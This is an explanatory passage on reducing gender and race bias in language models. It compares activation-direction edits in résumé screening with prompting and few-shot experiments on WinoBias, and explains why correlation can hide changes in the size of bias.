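Setting b = 0 gives the projection formula from the first section, which removes the gender direction completely. In a made-up example, the average vector extends 5 units along u for men and 3 for women, so the midpoint is 4. A vector at 4.8 would move to 4 with this method and to 0 with complete removal. Zero is far from anything the model normally produces, which may be why complete removal left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

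The edit worked on real résumés even though the directions came from short artificial scenarios. With the details about Meta, it reduced Mistral's gender gap from 6.8 to 2.4 points. In another test, with details about General Motors and the demand for selectivity, the four models' gaps ranged from 1.6 to 3.5 points before the edit and were at most about 1 point in either direction after it.

This is good evidence that the edit works in new contexts, but not that it works for new signs of gender, because names and pronouns conveyed gender in both the scenarios and the résumés. Karvonen and Marks did test new signs of race, by removing the names and adding membership in an alumni group from either a historically Black or a mostly White college. Mistral favored candidates from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points before the edit and those from the mostly White colleges by 1.0 point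 after it.

Karvonen and Marks report that bias after the edit was typically below 1% and always below 2.5%. These limits apply to averages over the four anti-bias instructions, in which opposite gaps can cancel. With one instruction, the edit increased Gemma 3 12B's preference for women from 3.6 to 5.4 points. With another, it changed a 0.5-point preference for women into a 3.2-point preference for men. The model's average gap, regardless of direction, fell only from 2.6 to 2.3 points. Each of these gaps is based on 222 decisions per gender, so chance may account for part of them.

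### What the edit costs

Three of the four models lost little general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, the set of knowledge questions, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral, 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B.

The edit also changed how many people got an interview. With the details about Meta, Gemma 3 12B's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but this can't fully explain them. Gemma 3 12B had accepted 52% of the men and 55% of the women before the edit, so equal treatment alone would have left the overall rate near those figures. The edit probably also changed something unrelated to gender or race.

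This method requires access to the model's internals, because software has to read and replace the vectors at every layer and every token. The companies that run GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini could use it, but their customers can't, because they only send and receive text.

### An edit that transferred poorly

Internal edits don't always work in new contexts. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) studied racial bias in two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which decided on university admissions and job applications from short profiles. In Gemma, Nguyen and Tan searched for a 500-dimensional part of the internal vectors that affected decisions in the same way as changing the applicant's name. Replacing this part with its average over many applicants reduced bias by 37% to 57%.

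Editing the part of the model identified with admissions profiles also reduced bias in hiring, but the method could fail when the admissions prompt was reworded or stated the applicant's race directly. The method transferred even less well in Llama.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and derived one direction for each attribute from 116 varied scenarios. Nguyen and Tan searched a much larger space using profiles that all followed one template, so their result may have captured features of that template. Testing both methods on the same model, first with one template and then with many, would show whether varying the text matters.

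Anti-bias instructions also worked badly in these small models. An instruction not to discriminate raised Gemma's bias score in hiring from 8.6 to 20.3. Other instructions reduced the score to zero, but only because the model rejected every applicant.

### Comparing bias with and without a prompt

An instruction can reduce a model's bias without changing which occupations it associates with women or men. Sivakumar and colleagues tested this with WinoBias sentences on Llama 3 8B and 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B, in the "bias after prompting" study described in the section on later training.

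To measure the original bias, they gave the model a sentence, such as one in which a flutist asks a drummer whether she liked a piece of music, and had it complete a statement about who "she" refers to. To measure bias after prompting, they turned the same sentence into a multiple-choice question with the flutist, the drummer and "Unknown" as options. An occupation's bias is again how much more often the model chooses it with a male pronoun than with a female one, here in percentage points. The overall score is the average absolute bias across the 40 occupations.

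They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of biases:

ρ = Σ_j (x_j − x̄)(y_j − ȳ) / √( Σ_j (x_j − x̄)² · Σ_j (y_j − ȳ)² )

Here x_j is the original bias for occupation j, y_j is its bias after prompting, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The result is 1 if the points (x_j, y_j) lie exactly on a rising straight line.

The correlation was at least 0.94 in all four models, but it doesn't measure whether the biases were equally large. In an invented example, a prompt changes the biases of four occupations from +40, +20, −20 and −40 to +20, +10, −10 and −20. The average size falls from 30 to 15, but the correlation is exactly 1, because multiplying every y_j by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator of the formula equally. Similarly, Llama 3 70B's overall bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 with the multiple-choice prompt, while the correlation was 0.94.

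The correlation can be high even if the occupations change order. Half of the WinoBias occupations are stereotypically male and half are stereotypically female. If the biases in the two groups average +30 and −30, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group, randomly reordering the occupations within their groups would still give an expected correlation of about 900/(900 + 100), or 0.90. The correlation therefore mainly shows that the direction of each occupation's bias stays the same.

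### Examples about other occupations

Sivakumar and colleagues also put between 20 and 100 solved examples in the prompt for Llama 3 8B. The examples were stereotypical, anti-stereotypical, or a balanced mixture that also included ambiguous sentences with "Unknown" as the answer. One set used occupations from the WinoBias test. Another used occupations from Winogender, after they had removed duplicates and synonyms, such as "physician" and "doctor". The second set therefore tests whether the examples' benefit extends to occupations that don't appear in them.

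The table shows the overall bias with 100 examples and, in parentheses, the correlation. Without examples, the bias was 27.8 and the correlation was 0.98.

| Examples | Occupations from the test | Other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 30.6 (0.97) | 26.5 (0.97) |
| Anti-stereotypical | 20.6 (0.92) | 16.8 (0.90) |
| Balanced mixture | 18.3 (0.91) | 16.8 (0.90) |

Examples about other occupations worked at least as well as examples about the tested ones, giving lower bias in 13 of 15 comparisons across all numbers and types of examples. The lowest bias, 15.1, came from 100 anti-stereotypical examples that featured the model's most biased test occupations more often. The correlation remained at 0.90 or above throughout.

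In sentences where only one answer is right, the balanced mixture about other occupations also lowered Llama's accuracy, from 94.9% without examples to 80.9%. The mixture may have taught the model to answer "Unknown" more often, even when the sentence had a clear answer. If it did so equally often for every occupation, all the biases would shrink in proportion, which would explain both the lower bias and the high correlation. This wouldn't explain the effect of the anti-stereotypical examples, which never had "Unknown" as the answer.

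### Prompts that reversed the stereotype

Ordinary anti-bias instructions had little effect in this task. The most effective one reduced Llama 3 8B's bias from 27.8 to 25.8. Asking the model to reconsider its answer slightly increased the bias.

Other prompts did reverse the correlation. When Sivakumar and colleagues put a statement such as "most flutists are men, and most drummers are women" before each question, Llama 3 8B's bias fell to 9.3 and the correlation became −0.47. In Llama 3 70B, the correlation became −0.74, but the bias nearly doubled, from 9.9 to 18.1, because the model now favored the opposite stereotypes. The correlation therefore doesn't reliably show whether a model is fair. The method also requires knowing the stereotype for every occupation in advance.

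A two-step prompt from earlier work was more promising, but its results varied between models. It asks the question first with neutral placeholders and then with the original words. In Llama 3 8B, bias fell to 5.7 and the correlation to 0.69. In Mistral, bias fell only to 16.4, and the correlation was still 0.95.

### Implications for fine-tuning and CDA

Neither Karvonen and Marks nor Sivakumar and colleagues tested CDA or fine-tuned a model to reduce bias. The chat models' developers may already have trained them to be less biased, but how much this affected the results is unknown.

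Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that developers should remove bias from the model before anyone adapts it with prompts. This is plausible given their results, but they didn't test it. Prompting didn't change the weights, so it isn't surprising that the associations persisted. CDA does change the weights, and the correlation afterward could be very different.

*BiasFreeBench*, by Xu and colleagues, compared prompts with training. Fine-tuning on StereoSet left Llama 3.1 8B's share of bias-free answers on BBQ at about 52%. Asking the original model to think step by step and avoid bias raised it to 82.8%. But the fine-tuned model had to apply what it learned from StereoSet to BBQ, while the prompt asked for unbiased answers during the test. All the questions were ambiguous, so a prompt that made the model say "Unknown" every time would have scored 100%.

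People can also apply the idea behind CDA while a model is in use, without retraining it. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* reports that a simple version of this fails to meet fairness requirements for individual cases. Because CDA training uses counterfactuals differently, by training on swapped sentences, the result doesn't directly apply to it.

The results of the internal edits are more encouraging for training methods. If one direction influences decisions about many résumés, training the model to rely less on that direction could also reduce bias in many contexts. But fine-tuning doesn't necessarily reduce this reliance. In the story-writing experiment, Llama kept most of its encoded gender associations after fine-tuning, and its stories remained biased.

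Both experiments suggest ways to test a model after CDA. The résumé test could compare the debiased model with the original, with and without details about the company, at the same overall acceptance rate. The correlation could help interpret results such as the 94% reduction in BERT. If the small remaining preferences still correlated strongly with the original ones, training would have weakened the stereotypes without removing their pattern.
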